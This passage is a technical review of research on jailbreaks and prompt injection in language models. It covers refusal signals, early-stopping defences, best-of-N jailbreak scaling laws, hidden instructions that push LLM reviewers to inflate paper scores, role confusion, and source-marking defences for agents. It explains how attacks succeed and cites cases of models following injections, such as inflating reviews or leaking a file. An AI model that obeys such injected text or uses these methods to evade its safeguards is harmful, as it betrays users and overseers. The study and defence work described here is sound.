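In 40.0% of failed attempts, the score favoured complying before the reply but favoured refusing on average during it. Only 7.7% of successful attempts showed this reversal. Given the number of successes and failures, these rates imply that about 89% of the attempts with a reversal failed. About half of those without one succeeded, so the absence of a reversal does little to predict the outcome.

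It would be natural to read these reversals as the evidence crossing a boundary, but the position of zero depends on the word lists. Park and colleagues tried several lists on the same 60 attempts with Llama:

| Word lists | Average score before reply | Average score during reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.55 | −1.44 |
| More compliance words | +4.00 | +0.52 |
| Only five words in total | −2.61 | −1.57 |

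Only the original lists give a reversal on average, but all three separated successful from failed attempts about equally well before the reply, with AUCs of 0.964 to 0.971. The score can therefore rank attempts, but a score of zero doesn't mean that an attempt is equally likely to succeed or fail. With the conversation jailbreak, Mistral's average score before the reply was +4.51, but 95% of the attempts failed.

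### Stopping a reply early

Park and colleagues used the score to interrupt jailbreaks. If refusal words are not ahead at any of the first five tokens, their rule stops the reply and substitutes a standard refusal. This reduced the overall jailbreak success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. The rule stopped all the fictional-scenario jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded in Mistral and Gemma, but none of the successful conversation jailbreaks in any of the four models.

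The rule stopped none of the replies to ordinary harmless questions. This is surprising, since one would expect a helpful reply to contain no early sign of refusal. The likely explanation is again that the score's zero point is arbitrary. With the optimised string, the average score during replies to harmless requests favoured refusing in three of the four models, so the score can favour refusal words even when the model isn't refusing.

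When harmless requests had the format of a jailbreak, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0% of the replies. A version that also required a sign of harm before the reply reduced this to 12.6%. Both versions need the model's full logits, because the 20 most probable tokens, which are all that some commercial services reveal, include too few of the listed words.

### Refusal signals across layers

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from changing activations at different layers and tokens and observing the effect on refusal. A small set of activations in earlier layers contributed to refusal, and this pattern often persisted when a jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal at the end of the network. A detector based on this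 pattern improved detection of several kinds of jailbreak in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models.

Hoffend (2025), a student, described what looks like the same effect in a post about Llama 3.1 70B. He measured the distance between the model's activations for harmful and harmless versions of a request, then subtracted the distance between its activations for two harmless paraphrases. For plainly worded harmful requests, the difference peaked at layers 75 to 77 of 80 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%.

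Hoffend suggests that the late layers may override a harm signal, but notes that he did not test harmless requests in a jailbreak format. Also, in his published jailbreak example, the supposedly harmless version is the same request without the jailbreak text, so the distance between the two would measure the model's response to the added text rather than its recognition of harm.

Whether a model refuses may depend on how it generates text as well as on its internal representations. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues compared ordinary models, which write one token after another, with diffusion models, which can work on many tokens in parallel, in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*. They conclude that the sampling method plays a central role in refusal, separately from what the model has learned. They also found harmful replies in which the internal signal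 had partly recovered toward refusal, although the text showed no sign of it. A single threshold applied before the reply can't easily explain these cases, because something relevant to refusal was still changing while the model wrote.

In Llama, by contrast, Park and colleagues found that their score for the words usually moved one token before the activations moved along the refusal direction. This fits a feedback loop in which each chosen token changes the model's next internal state.

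### Restoring refusal with a few changes

These studies mostly observe signals, but Kumar and Ahuja (2026) changed them in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then searches for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that make the model refuse again.

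For each change, LOCA takes one token in one layer of the jailbreak and sets its value along one direction to the value from the plain request. The directions come from a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, and each represents an interpretable concept, such as harmful requests or computer code. LOCA makes the change that it estimates will bring the probabilities for the first token of the reply closest to those for the plain request, then recalculates its estimates and chooses again.

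In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with about six changes on average. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison, generally failed even after 20 changes. In Gemma 3 27B, LOCA needed about nine changes and succeeded reliably only from the middle layers onward. Earlier steering experiments had induced refusal by changing every token of the prompt, which could mean 50 to 200 tokens.

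In one example, two changes at layer 11 of Llama were enough. One strengthened a concept that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened one associated with harmless programming questions. At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five, and the last one strengthened a concept that normally responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that concept.

In early layers, LOCA's useful changes were mostly to tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, they shifted toward punctuation and the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. This is consistent with a model moving information from the request to the place where the reply begins.

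LOCA also offers a test of whether contributions add up. If they did, ranking all the changes once and applying the best ones together would work as well as recalculating after every change. In Gemma 2 2B, recalculating worked better, so the value of one change depended on which others were already in place. This doesn't prove that the contributions interact in log-odds, because LOCA compares probabilities across the entire vocabulary. The best next change on that measure can vary even if every change adds a constant amount to each logit.

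Kumar and Ahuja counted a refusal as restored when the first token matched that of the original refusal. They found cases where this test was misleading. The count of six also doesn't measure the size of the changes, each of which could be large.

### Trying again and again

Sampling gives an attacker another way to overcome the margin. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

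$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With 100 attempts, as in the earlier example, a nudge that moves the log-odds from −6 to −4 raises this chance from 22% to 84%. Without the nudge, the attacker would need about 730 attempts to reach 84%. When $p$ is small, it is approximately $e^L$, and the formula becomes

$$1-e^{-Ne^L}$$

Adding $\delta$ to the log-odds therefore has the same effect as making $e^\delta$ times as many attempts. A nudge of 2 is equivalent to making 7.4 times as many attempts, and making 100 attempts instead of one is equivalent to a nudge of about 4.6.

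Each attempt starts afresh, so nothing accumulates from one attempt to the next. The process resembles extrema detection, in which the first sample that is strong enough determines the choice. A success rate that rises smoothly with the number of attempts is therefore not evidence that a model integrates anything.

The calculation changes when requests have different starting log-odds. Suppose half of them start at −4 and the other half at −10. The average success rate on one attempt is 0.9%. If every request had that rate, 1,000 attempts at each would succeed on nearly all of them. In the mixed set, 1,000 attempts succeed on nearly all of the first half but only 4% of the second, for a total of 52%. Later attempts gain less because the remaining requests are mostly those with the lowest success rates.

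### Polynomial and exponential growth

After $N$ attempts, the requests that have never succeeded are mostly those with log-odds below about $-\ln N$, which is −4.6 after 100 attempts and −9.2 after 10,000. Success at large $N$ therefore depends on how many requests have very low log-odds. Three theories published in 2026 make different assumptions about these requests.

| Assumption about the most firmly refused requests | Share still refused as $N$ grows |
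|---|---|
| Lowering the log-odds cutoff by one always leaves the same fraction of requests below it | Falls as a fixed power of $N$ |
| The logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve | Falls as a power of $N$ that gradually steepens |
| Every request has at least some minimum chance of success | Eventually falls exponentially |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make the first assumption. They describe the success rates of different requests with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests still refused after many attempts is then approximately

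$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, the success rate is 9% after one attempt, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the jailbreak success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of jailbreaks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one jailbreak was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A jailbreak's success on one attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts.

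Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for both polynomial and exponential growth. They assume that attempts on a request are independent and consider the probability $P$ that a single reply is safe. This varies between requests, up to a maximum of $e^{-\mu}$. Close to the maximum, they assume that the share of requests within a small relative distance $\varepsilon$ of it is proportional to $\varepsilon^\nu$. The share still refused after many attempts is then

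$$C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and only the polynomial part remains. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of an unsafe reply, $\mu$ is about 0.01. The exponential part is then 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000, by which point almost every request has received an unsafe reply.

Halder and colleagues observed slow, polynomial growth without a jailbreak. With one, growth was much faster in Llama 3.2 3B but remained approximately polynomial in the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5. They explain the difference with a simplified model from physics, in which each reply is a string built from two possible tokens and replies fall into safe and unsafe groups. In this model, a weak jailbreak slightly increases the weight of the unsafe groups and leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request some minimum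 chance of an unsafe reply.

Adding a constant $\delta$ to every request's log-odds could not produce this change. It is equivalent to multiplying the number of attempts by $e^\delta$. Under the polynomial law, this reduces the share still refused by a constant factor but leaves the exponent the same, and it does not create a minimum. If a jailbreak does change polynomial growth into exponential growth, it must move the most firmly refused requests further than the others.

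### Whether the exponential growth is real

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the exponential growth. In his model, every request has its own barrier, $B$, and each random variation of its wording adds another barrier, $\eta$. At temperature $T$, the chance of an unsafe reply is

$$p = e^{-(B+\eta/T)}$$

The two barriers add in the logarithm of $p$, which is nearly the log-odds when $p$ is small. Temperature affects only $\eta$, whereas in a choice between two tokens it divides the whole log-odds. When Biroli predicted results at new temperatures, leaving $B$ unaffected by temperature reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5. So the arithmetic for a single token doesn't apply directly to the safety of an entire reply.

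Biroli fitted the model to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests, then tested its predictions on up to 10,000 variations in two small Qwen models. Its estimates of the share of requests still refused were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred.

The growth eventually became exponential, but Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests. In any finite set, one request is the hardest. Once attempts have succeeded on all the others, the share still refused depends on that request alone and must fall exponentially. When Biroli used larger subsets of the 400 requests, the switch to exponential growth came later, as this explanation predicts. If there were a true minimum chance of success, the switch would stop moving later once the set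 was large enough. Testing for such a minimum would therefore take many more requests and more attempts.

Errors in judging the replies can also create a false minimum. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly labels 0.1% of its replies as harmful. After 1,000 attempts per request, 63% of requests would seem to have succeeded, and the remaining share would keep shrinking exponentially with more attempts. Biroli's two automated judges labelled 4.4% and 0.3% of the same replies as unsafe. In a blind check of one model's replies, only 14% of those flagged by the first judge were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the second. The change to exponential growth in that model came at about 100 attempts with the first judge and at about 20,000, estimated from a fit, with the second.

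## Prompt injection as a race between instructions

In a prompt injection, the model receives two competing instructions, whereas a jailbreak pits a request against the model's safety training. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to do something else. The agent can do only the user's task, follow the injected instruction, or stop and ask the user.

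Suppose doing the task has a score of 4, following the injected instruction has a score of 2, and asking has a score of 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. A nudge that adds 2 to the injected instruction's score brings the first two options to about 50% each, and asking falls to 1%. The odds of doing the task rather than asking stay at 55 to 1, because they don't depend on the third option's score. Psychologists call this property Luce's choice axiom.

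With three options, a defence can raise the score for asking instead of weakening the injected instruction. Adding 4 to the original score for asking would reduce the chance of following the injection from 12% to 6%, though the agent would also ask 47% of the time.

### What a race would add

A race between options can produce exactly the same choice probabilities as softmax. Suppose each option finishes at random, at a constant rate proportional to $e^{u_i}$, where $u_i$ is its score. Its chance of finishing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. So we can't conclude that instructions race just from how often a model follows each one.

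Decision times could distinguish this race from a drift-diffusion model. The average finishing time in the race is one divided by the sum of the rates. Adding 2 to the injected instruction raises that sum from 63 to 110, so decisions should take 43% less time on average. In a drift-diffusion model, strengthening the weaker of two options reduces the drift and makes decisions slower.

In a race, each option can also have its own boundary. A cautious agent could need much more support for sending money than for writing a summary, which would give the other options more time to reach their boundaries first.

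Repeating an instruction is another way to test the race model. If nine copies of an instruction race separately, their combined rate is nine times that of one copy, which adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the instruction's log-odds of beating each rival. If the copies all feed one accumulator, the effect could be larger. If the model's output depends only on whether the instruction is present, extra copies should have no effect.

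### Repetition and position

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid text in conference papers instructing LLM reviewers to write favourable reviews. In a controlled study of Gemini 3 Flash, they separately varied the number of copies, location and wording of this text, and counted how many papers that had originally scored below 8 out of 10 received a higher score.

| Feature varied | Share of papers whose score rose |
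|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 copies | 58%, 47%, 52%, 48%, 51% |
| Four locations, from top to bottom | 73%, 58%, 58%, 91% |
| Five wordings | 37% to 100% |

If each copy had raced separately, the 58% for one copy would have risen to about 93% for nine. Most of the percentages fit a sample of 79 papers, so differences of several points could be chance, but a rise that large would have been hard to miss. The result is evidence against an accumulator that responds to the amount of text, but not against one that weighs information, because repeating an instruction adds no new information. In many-shot prompts, where the effect did grow with the number of examples, the examples were all different.

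The most effective wording raised every score, but only 28% of those reviews listed fewer weaknesses. Like the rewards in the line-length experiment, the injection seems to have changed the final answer more than the judgement behind it.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied position in more detail. They gave 14 open models harmless but incompatible instructions, such as two ways of capitalising the same words. They kept the text of each instruction the same and changed only how it reached the model. When two instructions shared a message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the two came in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. In Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned off, it fell from 85% to 26%.

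A leaky competing accumulator with fixed settings can favour early or late evidence, but can't easily do both. The models seem to respond to the structure of the conversation as well as word order. In the Qwen 3 models, the later message's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when the user's task came after both instructions. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read an instruction placed after the task as a correction to it.

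### Whether the effects add

In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the effect of chat role depended on position. Laddha and colleagues put a policy either in the developer message, which is supposed to have authority over the user, or in a user message as labelled text. Using the developer message raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points when the policy came first and 33 when it came last. The bend in the logistic curve can't explain this difference, because the effects also differ in log-odds, at roughly 0.2 and 1.8. If role and position each added a constant to the log-odds, those two values would be equal.

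The same injected phrase can also have opposite effects in different models. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), adding a phrase that claimed to override earlier instructions reduced compliance from 32% to 24% in Claude Opus (−0.4 in log-odds) and from 12% to 6% in GPT-5.2 (−0.7), but raised it from 44% to 60% in Claude Sonnet (+0.6). Training may have taught some models to treat such phrases as a warning sign.

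Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, found that the effects of wording and position also depend on the user's task. They inserted questions into documents and asked models to translate, edit or extract information from them. A model could answer the inserted question (following the injection), process it as part of the document, or ignore it. Across 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, models answered plain questions 12% of the time. One attack-style wording raised this to 37%, while others mainly made the models ignore the text. In editing tasks, moving the question from the start of the document to the middle lowered the answer rate in all 48 combinations, by an average of 33 percentage points. In translation, moving it from the start to the end raised the rate by 11.5 points.

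In 21% of the editing replies, the model both answered the question and processed it as text. A race with a single winner can't represent this outcome, which would require a separate decision about each instruction so that both could succeed.

Some effects may not show up because compliance is already close to its ceiling. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that the strictness of an embedded instruction did not predict compliance, but compliance was above 85% for most combinations of model and instruction, where the logistic curve is fairly flat. Low compliance can also reflect inability rather than resistance. On one conflicting instruction, compliance rose from 26% in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 95% in one with 32 billion, mainly because the small model could not carry out the instruction.

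### From two instructions to five

Luce's axiom makes the testable prediction that, if each instruction has a fixed strength, the results of two-way conflicts determine what happens when three or more instructions compete. Laddha and colleagues show how this could fail by describing two hypothetical models with identical two-way results. In both, A and B are evenly matched, and each beats C 70% of the time. But in a three-way conflict, A wins 50% of the time in one model and 20% in the other. In the second model, A would beat B mostly on occasions when C would beat both, so those wins over B don't help A when C is present. A race could behave this way if noise were correlated across its accumulators.

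The researchers used results from conflicts between two instructions to forecast the outcomes of conflicts among three and five. A forecast scored 0% if it did no better than a uniform guess and 100% if it did as well as the actual frequencies for each set of sources in each order. Forecasts based on the instructions' order and the position of the user's task scored 60% to 76% for Qwen 3 models, but only 6% and 32% for the two gpt-oss models. Adding a fixed strength for each source improved on forecasts based on order alone in 15 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Fixed strengths therefore explain part of the outcomes, but much of an instruction's strength depends on its surroundings.

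When several sources contained instructions to do the same thing, the forecast added up their separate chances of winning, as if each were its own racer. In the Qwen 3.5 models, agreement helped by at most 5 points more than forecast. Support from different sources therefore seems to add up roughly as the forecast assumed, even though extra copies from one source had no effect in Li's experiment.

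In some models, the result depends on whether we count replies that follow neither instruction, such as those that ask a question. gpt-oss-20b followed a policy placed first in 63% of the replies that followed exactly one instruction, but in only 35% of all usable replies, because many replies followed neither. When models did choose one instruction, at most 3% of their replies mentioned the conflict or expressed uncertainty about it.

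### Mistaking who is speaking

An injected instruction might also succeed because the model mistakes it for something the user said. That would be a failure of discriminability rather than a bias toward obeying. Suppose a model obeys any text that sounds enough like its user, and the user's own text sounds, on average, 2 standard deviations more like the user than injected text does.

| | User's instructions obeyed | Injected instructions obeyed | $d'$ |
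|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| The model becomes readier to obey | 98% | 50% | 2 |
| The injection sounds more like the user | 84% | 50% | 1 |

As with refusals, the attack success rate alone could not tell the last two rows apart.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for such confusion inside models. Chat software puts tags around each piece of text to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. The researchers put different tags around identical text and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tags' effects on the activations. They then ran the classifiers on real user messages in tool tags. In four models, the classifiers gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user and no more than 20% that it came from a tool, which suggests that the text's style affected the activations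 more than its tag did.

The same measure predicted whether injections would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% in the group the classifier scored as least like user text to 70% in the group it scored as most like it, a difference of 4.7 in log-odds. The command was the same each time, but the surrounding text varied and might have made it more persuasive in other ways. The relationship held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text. They also tested injections that imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewriting these in a different style while keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

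Other results suggest that models give little weight to sources. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only whether a piece of information came from a trusted or untrusted source. When that information competed with other information, changing its source changed the agent's action in just 5.4% of cases. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) split the score of a model's next token into contributions from the system's instruction and the user's. The two contributions had opposite signs in only 26% of conflicts, although competing instructions should often produce opposite signs.

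But a model can also distinguish the sources of its instructions and still follow the wrong one. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models system and user instructions that conflicted on matters such as format and language. In Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system instruction only 10% of the time, a classifier applied to the activations just before the reply predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style reached 80%. On four of the conflicts, steering raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system instruction from 13% to 53%, or by 2.0 in log-odds.

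This shows that an internal signal can affect which instruction the model follows. It does not show that the model could tell where each instruction came from, because the classifier predicted only which instruction the model would follow, and a model that confused the sources would also have to represent that choice somewhere.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also compared these conflicts with ones in which both instructions came from the user. Llama followed an instruction 29 points less often when it came from the system, so it did respond to the difference. However, moving the instruction to the system also put it in a separate message, and Laddha's experiments suggest that this alone could have removed much of the instruction's advantage. Gemma 4 31B followed the system's instruction 45 points more often than expected from the comparison, which is harder to explain unless the model is somewhat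 sensitive to the source.

Confusion and bias can also operate together. If a model gives text gradually more authority as it looks more like the user's, greater confusion would itself add to the log-odds of obeying that text.

### Defences that mark the source

Many defences mark untrusted text. *INFUSE* (2026) describes one that puts labelled markers around everything an agent reads, with a reminder not to obey instructions inside them. If injections succeed because of a bias toward obeying, the reminder could help by making the model more reluctant to obey, much as system prompts mainly shifted the criterion for refusing in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. The model would then also tend to ignore harmless text that looks like an instruction. If injections succeed because of confusion, a good marker should let the model use the text without obeying it. But Ye's results suggest that ordinary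 markers will often fail, since style outweighed even genuine role tags.

*LTBD* (2026) therefore learns the markers by training the internal representations of four special tokens, which mark the beginning and end of trusted instructions and of untrusted data. It leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Hermon and colleagues' three outcomes can be used to compare what defences do. ISE and ASIDE build the distinction between instructions and data into the network. SecAlign trains the model to prefer replies that follow the legitimate instruction. DefensiveTokens adds learned tokens not tied to any particular source. The last two columns of the table below cover only the cases in which the undefended Llama 3.1 8B followed the injection.

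| Defence | Injections followed | Text ignored | Former failures processed as data | Former failures ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 8% | – | – |
| ISE | 14% | 20% | 44% | 20% |
| ASIDE | 6% | 25% | 36% | 22% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26% | 54% | 37% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 54% | 27% | 60% |

DefensiveTokens looks most like a shift toward ignoring suspicious text. With ISE and ASIDE, the model processed more of the former failures than it ignored, as expected if it could better distinguish instructions from data, but more injections also succeeded against them. SecAlign repaired the most failures even though it has no explicit source marker in the network, so the type of defence doesn't fully determine the result. All the injections were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to a defence might do better.

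A model can resist prompt injection without ignoring the inserted text. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further to prefer processing such text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which the extra training did not include, the share of replies that ignored the inserted text fell from 54% to 17%, while the share that obeyed it stayed at about 1%.

Some text will remain ambiguous, and the best criterion then depends on the costs. If obeying a malicious passage costs $C_{\text{sec}}$ and dropping a harmless one costs $C_{\text{fid}}$, the system should drop a passage when the probability that it is malicious exceeds

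$$\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}}+C_{\text{sec}}}$$

If obeying a malicious passage is 99 times as harmful as removing a legitimate one, the cutoff is a 1% chance that the passage is malicious. The cutoff should be much higher for a translation service, where missing text may do more harm than obeying a malicious passage.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof doesn't determine how rare failures can become, which matters more for an agent that reads thousands of documents.

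### Many documents and many steps

Suppose one web page in a hundred contains an injection, and an agent follows 2% of the injections it reads. The agent then has a 0.02% chance of following an injection on any one page, but an 18% chance of following at least one over 1,000 independent pages. A nudge that added 2 to the log-odds of following each injection would raise the 2% to 13%, and the risk over 1,000 pages to 73%.

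A perfect test score may therefore be weak evidence of safety on long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 followed none of the injections in Hermon and colleagues' 252 agent scenarios. Zero failures in 252 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, an agent that encountered 100 independent injections would have a 70% chance of following at least one.

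These calculations can go wrong if the agent never reaches some of the injections. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested an injection placed in the first, second or third tool output an agent was due to read. In GPT-4o mini, an older model, the success rate fell from 60% to 20% and then 10%, but the agent often finished before reaching the later outputs. Among runs long enough to reach the injection, it succeeded in 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7, respectively. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the agent never reached the injection, and there were too few runs to establish whether resistance also increased.

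Assuming independence causes a larger error when the same weakness recurs across documents. If 1% of agents always fail and the rest never do, only 1% will have failed after 100 documents, compared with 63% if each document independently had a 1% chance of making an agent fail.

Real results lie between these extremes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts on a small Qwen model were close to independent. Each attempt succeeded about 50% of the time, and the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6%, or 93.6% if the attacker kept resending the same prompt.

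*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found much larger departures from independence when attackers could revise their injections. Attackers had up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The original injection succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.49% against GPT-5.5. If all 64 attempts had been independent and as likely to succeed as the original, attackers would have succeeded on 73% of tasks against Sonnet and 27% against GPT-5.5. They actually succeeded on 31% and 65%. Sonnet's rate was lower than predicted, probably because many tasks remained hard to attack however often the attacker tried. GPT-5.5's rate was higher, which suggests that revising the injections made them more effective.

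The failures also overlapped between models. Attackers succeeded against all seven models on 28% of the tasks, but if the models had failed independently, the figure would have been at most 13%. On about nine in ten of the tasks where attackers succeeded against Sonnet, the most resistant model, they also succeeded against the other six. A second model that checks the first would therefore provide less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

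An agent that follows one injected instruction may be more likely to follow another in the next document it reads during the same run. Its earlier actions stay in its context, and the study of conversational inertia found that agents tend to imitate their earlier actions.

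## Whether longer reasoning weakens or strengthens a nudge

If longer reasoning acts like a wider boundary in a drift-diffusion model, a nudge that only shifts the starting point should matter less the longer a model reasons. But a nudge strong enough to reverse the drift should matter more, because the model has more time to accumulate evidence in the nudged direction.

To test whether longer reasoning weakens or strengthens a nudge, experimenters have to set the amount of reasoning themselves. Models reason for longer on hard problems, so comparing a model's long reasoning traces with its short ones also compares hard problems with easier ones. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, gave maths problems to a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and asked it for an answer every 512 tokens. Accuracy among the traces still running fell by 4.4 percentage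 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces that kept going gained 20.0 points. The average fell because traces on easier problems finished and dropped out, which lowered it by 24.4 points.

### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

A model that answers directly has largely committed to refusing or complying by its first few tokens. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for where four open reasoning models make this choice. They generated five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, then sampled five replies after each trace. Replies that followed the same trace varied much less than replies to the same request across different traces. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance scores (from 0 to 1) had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 among replies that followed the same trace.

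The researchers then chose requests for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model continue from each cut ten times. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer trained it to reason about safety policies, the outcome became certain more gradually.

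The Llama result contradicts a simple drift-diffusion account, in which a small early difference should fade as reasoning continues. It looks more like an accumulator in which an early lead reinforces itself. The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B fits drift diffusion but is weak evidence for it, because sampling token by token also moves the chance of complying gradually toward 0% or 100%. Both patterns come from requests that the models sometimes refuse and sometimes comply with, and may not hold for requests a model always refuses.

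In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when agents decide to follow a prompt injection. They replayed an agent's run up to the step where it first read the injection, then let it continue from there several times. When Qwen3-8B did not reason, differences between these starting points accounted for 91% of the variance in whether it followed the injection. When it did reason, they accounted for 62%, so more of the outcome depended on what the model wrote next. In banking tasks with mixed outcomes, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variance, and the first 70% accounted for 62%.

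Reasoning made Qwen3-8B's decisions less consistent, the opposite of what wider boundaries should do. The share of situations in which the model sometimes followed the injection and sometimes didn't rose from 7% to 28%, probably because each sampled reasoning token adds noise that a direct answer avoids. Switching reasoning on therefore changes more than the boundary, so comparing different amounts of reasoning is a fairer test.

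### More reasoning under attack

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), the first large study, found that more reasoning usually helped OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks. When the rules were unambiguous, such as an instruction to ignore marked text while solving a sum, the attack success rate often fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some settings it rose first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to carry out what the attacker wants. When requests for harmful help were ambiguous, attackers kept finding wordings that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them.

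Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open models. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. With larger budgets, models generally became better at ignoring injected instructions, as the prompt explicitly told them to. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, staying around 70% in Qwen3-8B.

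Later results are mixed. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that higher reasoning effort made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly more resistant to attack, though the attacking model was not retrained for each effort setting. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that switching reasoning on made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in seven of eight comparisons.

| Source | Model | Change in reasoning | Injections followed | Change in log-odds |
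|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 100 to 16,000 tokens | 65% to 25% | −1.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Off to on | 42% to 32% | −0.4 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | GPT-5.6-Terra | Low to high effort | 19.4% to 17.6% | −0.1 |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off to on | 62% to 80% | +0.9 |
| *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* | Qwen-Flash, banking tasks | Off to on | 33% to 66% | +1.4 |
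| Jia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Off to on | 6% to 51% | +2.8 |

A drift-diffusion model can fit results in either direction, because extra time makes the option favoured by the drift more likely to win. But without a head start, wider boundaries should only move success rates away from 50%. In banking tasks, reasoning lowered the injection's success rate from 60% to 38% in Qwen3-8B and raised it from 44% to 66% in Gemini, so both rates crossed 50%. Averaging over different situations can't easily explain the change in Qwen. Without reasoning, it followed the injection almost always or almost never in most situations, and wider boundaries should have barely changed the rates in those situations. A head start opposing the drift in each model could explain the crossings, but that assumption would be made only after seeing the results.

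What a model reasons about seems to matter more than how long it reasons. Jia and colleagues compared an injection posing as a message from the user with one that openly tried to override earlier instructions. Qwen3-8B reasoned for about as long in both cases (medians of 1,145 and 1,202 tokens). Reasoning lowered the success rate of the fake user message from 60% to 38% (0.9 in log-odds) and that of the open override from 36% to 29% (0.3). Reasoning can also help a model carry out a complicated injected task, which *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* suggests as an explanation for its results.

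For jailbreaks, the evidence that reasoning helps is weaker. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that models were easier to jailbreak when they reasoned. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort, and two of its three jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every setting. These results are at most weak evidence against accumulation, because Hu and Wang found that the effort setting changes the length of gpt-oss reasoning only modestly on many tasks.

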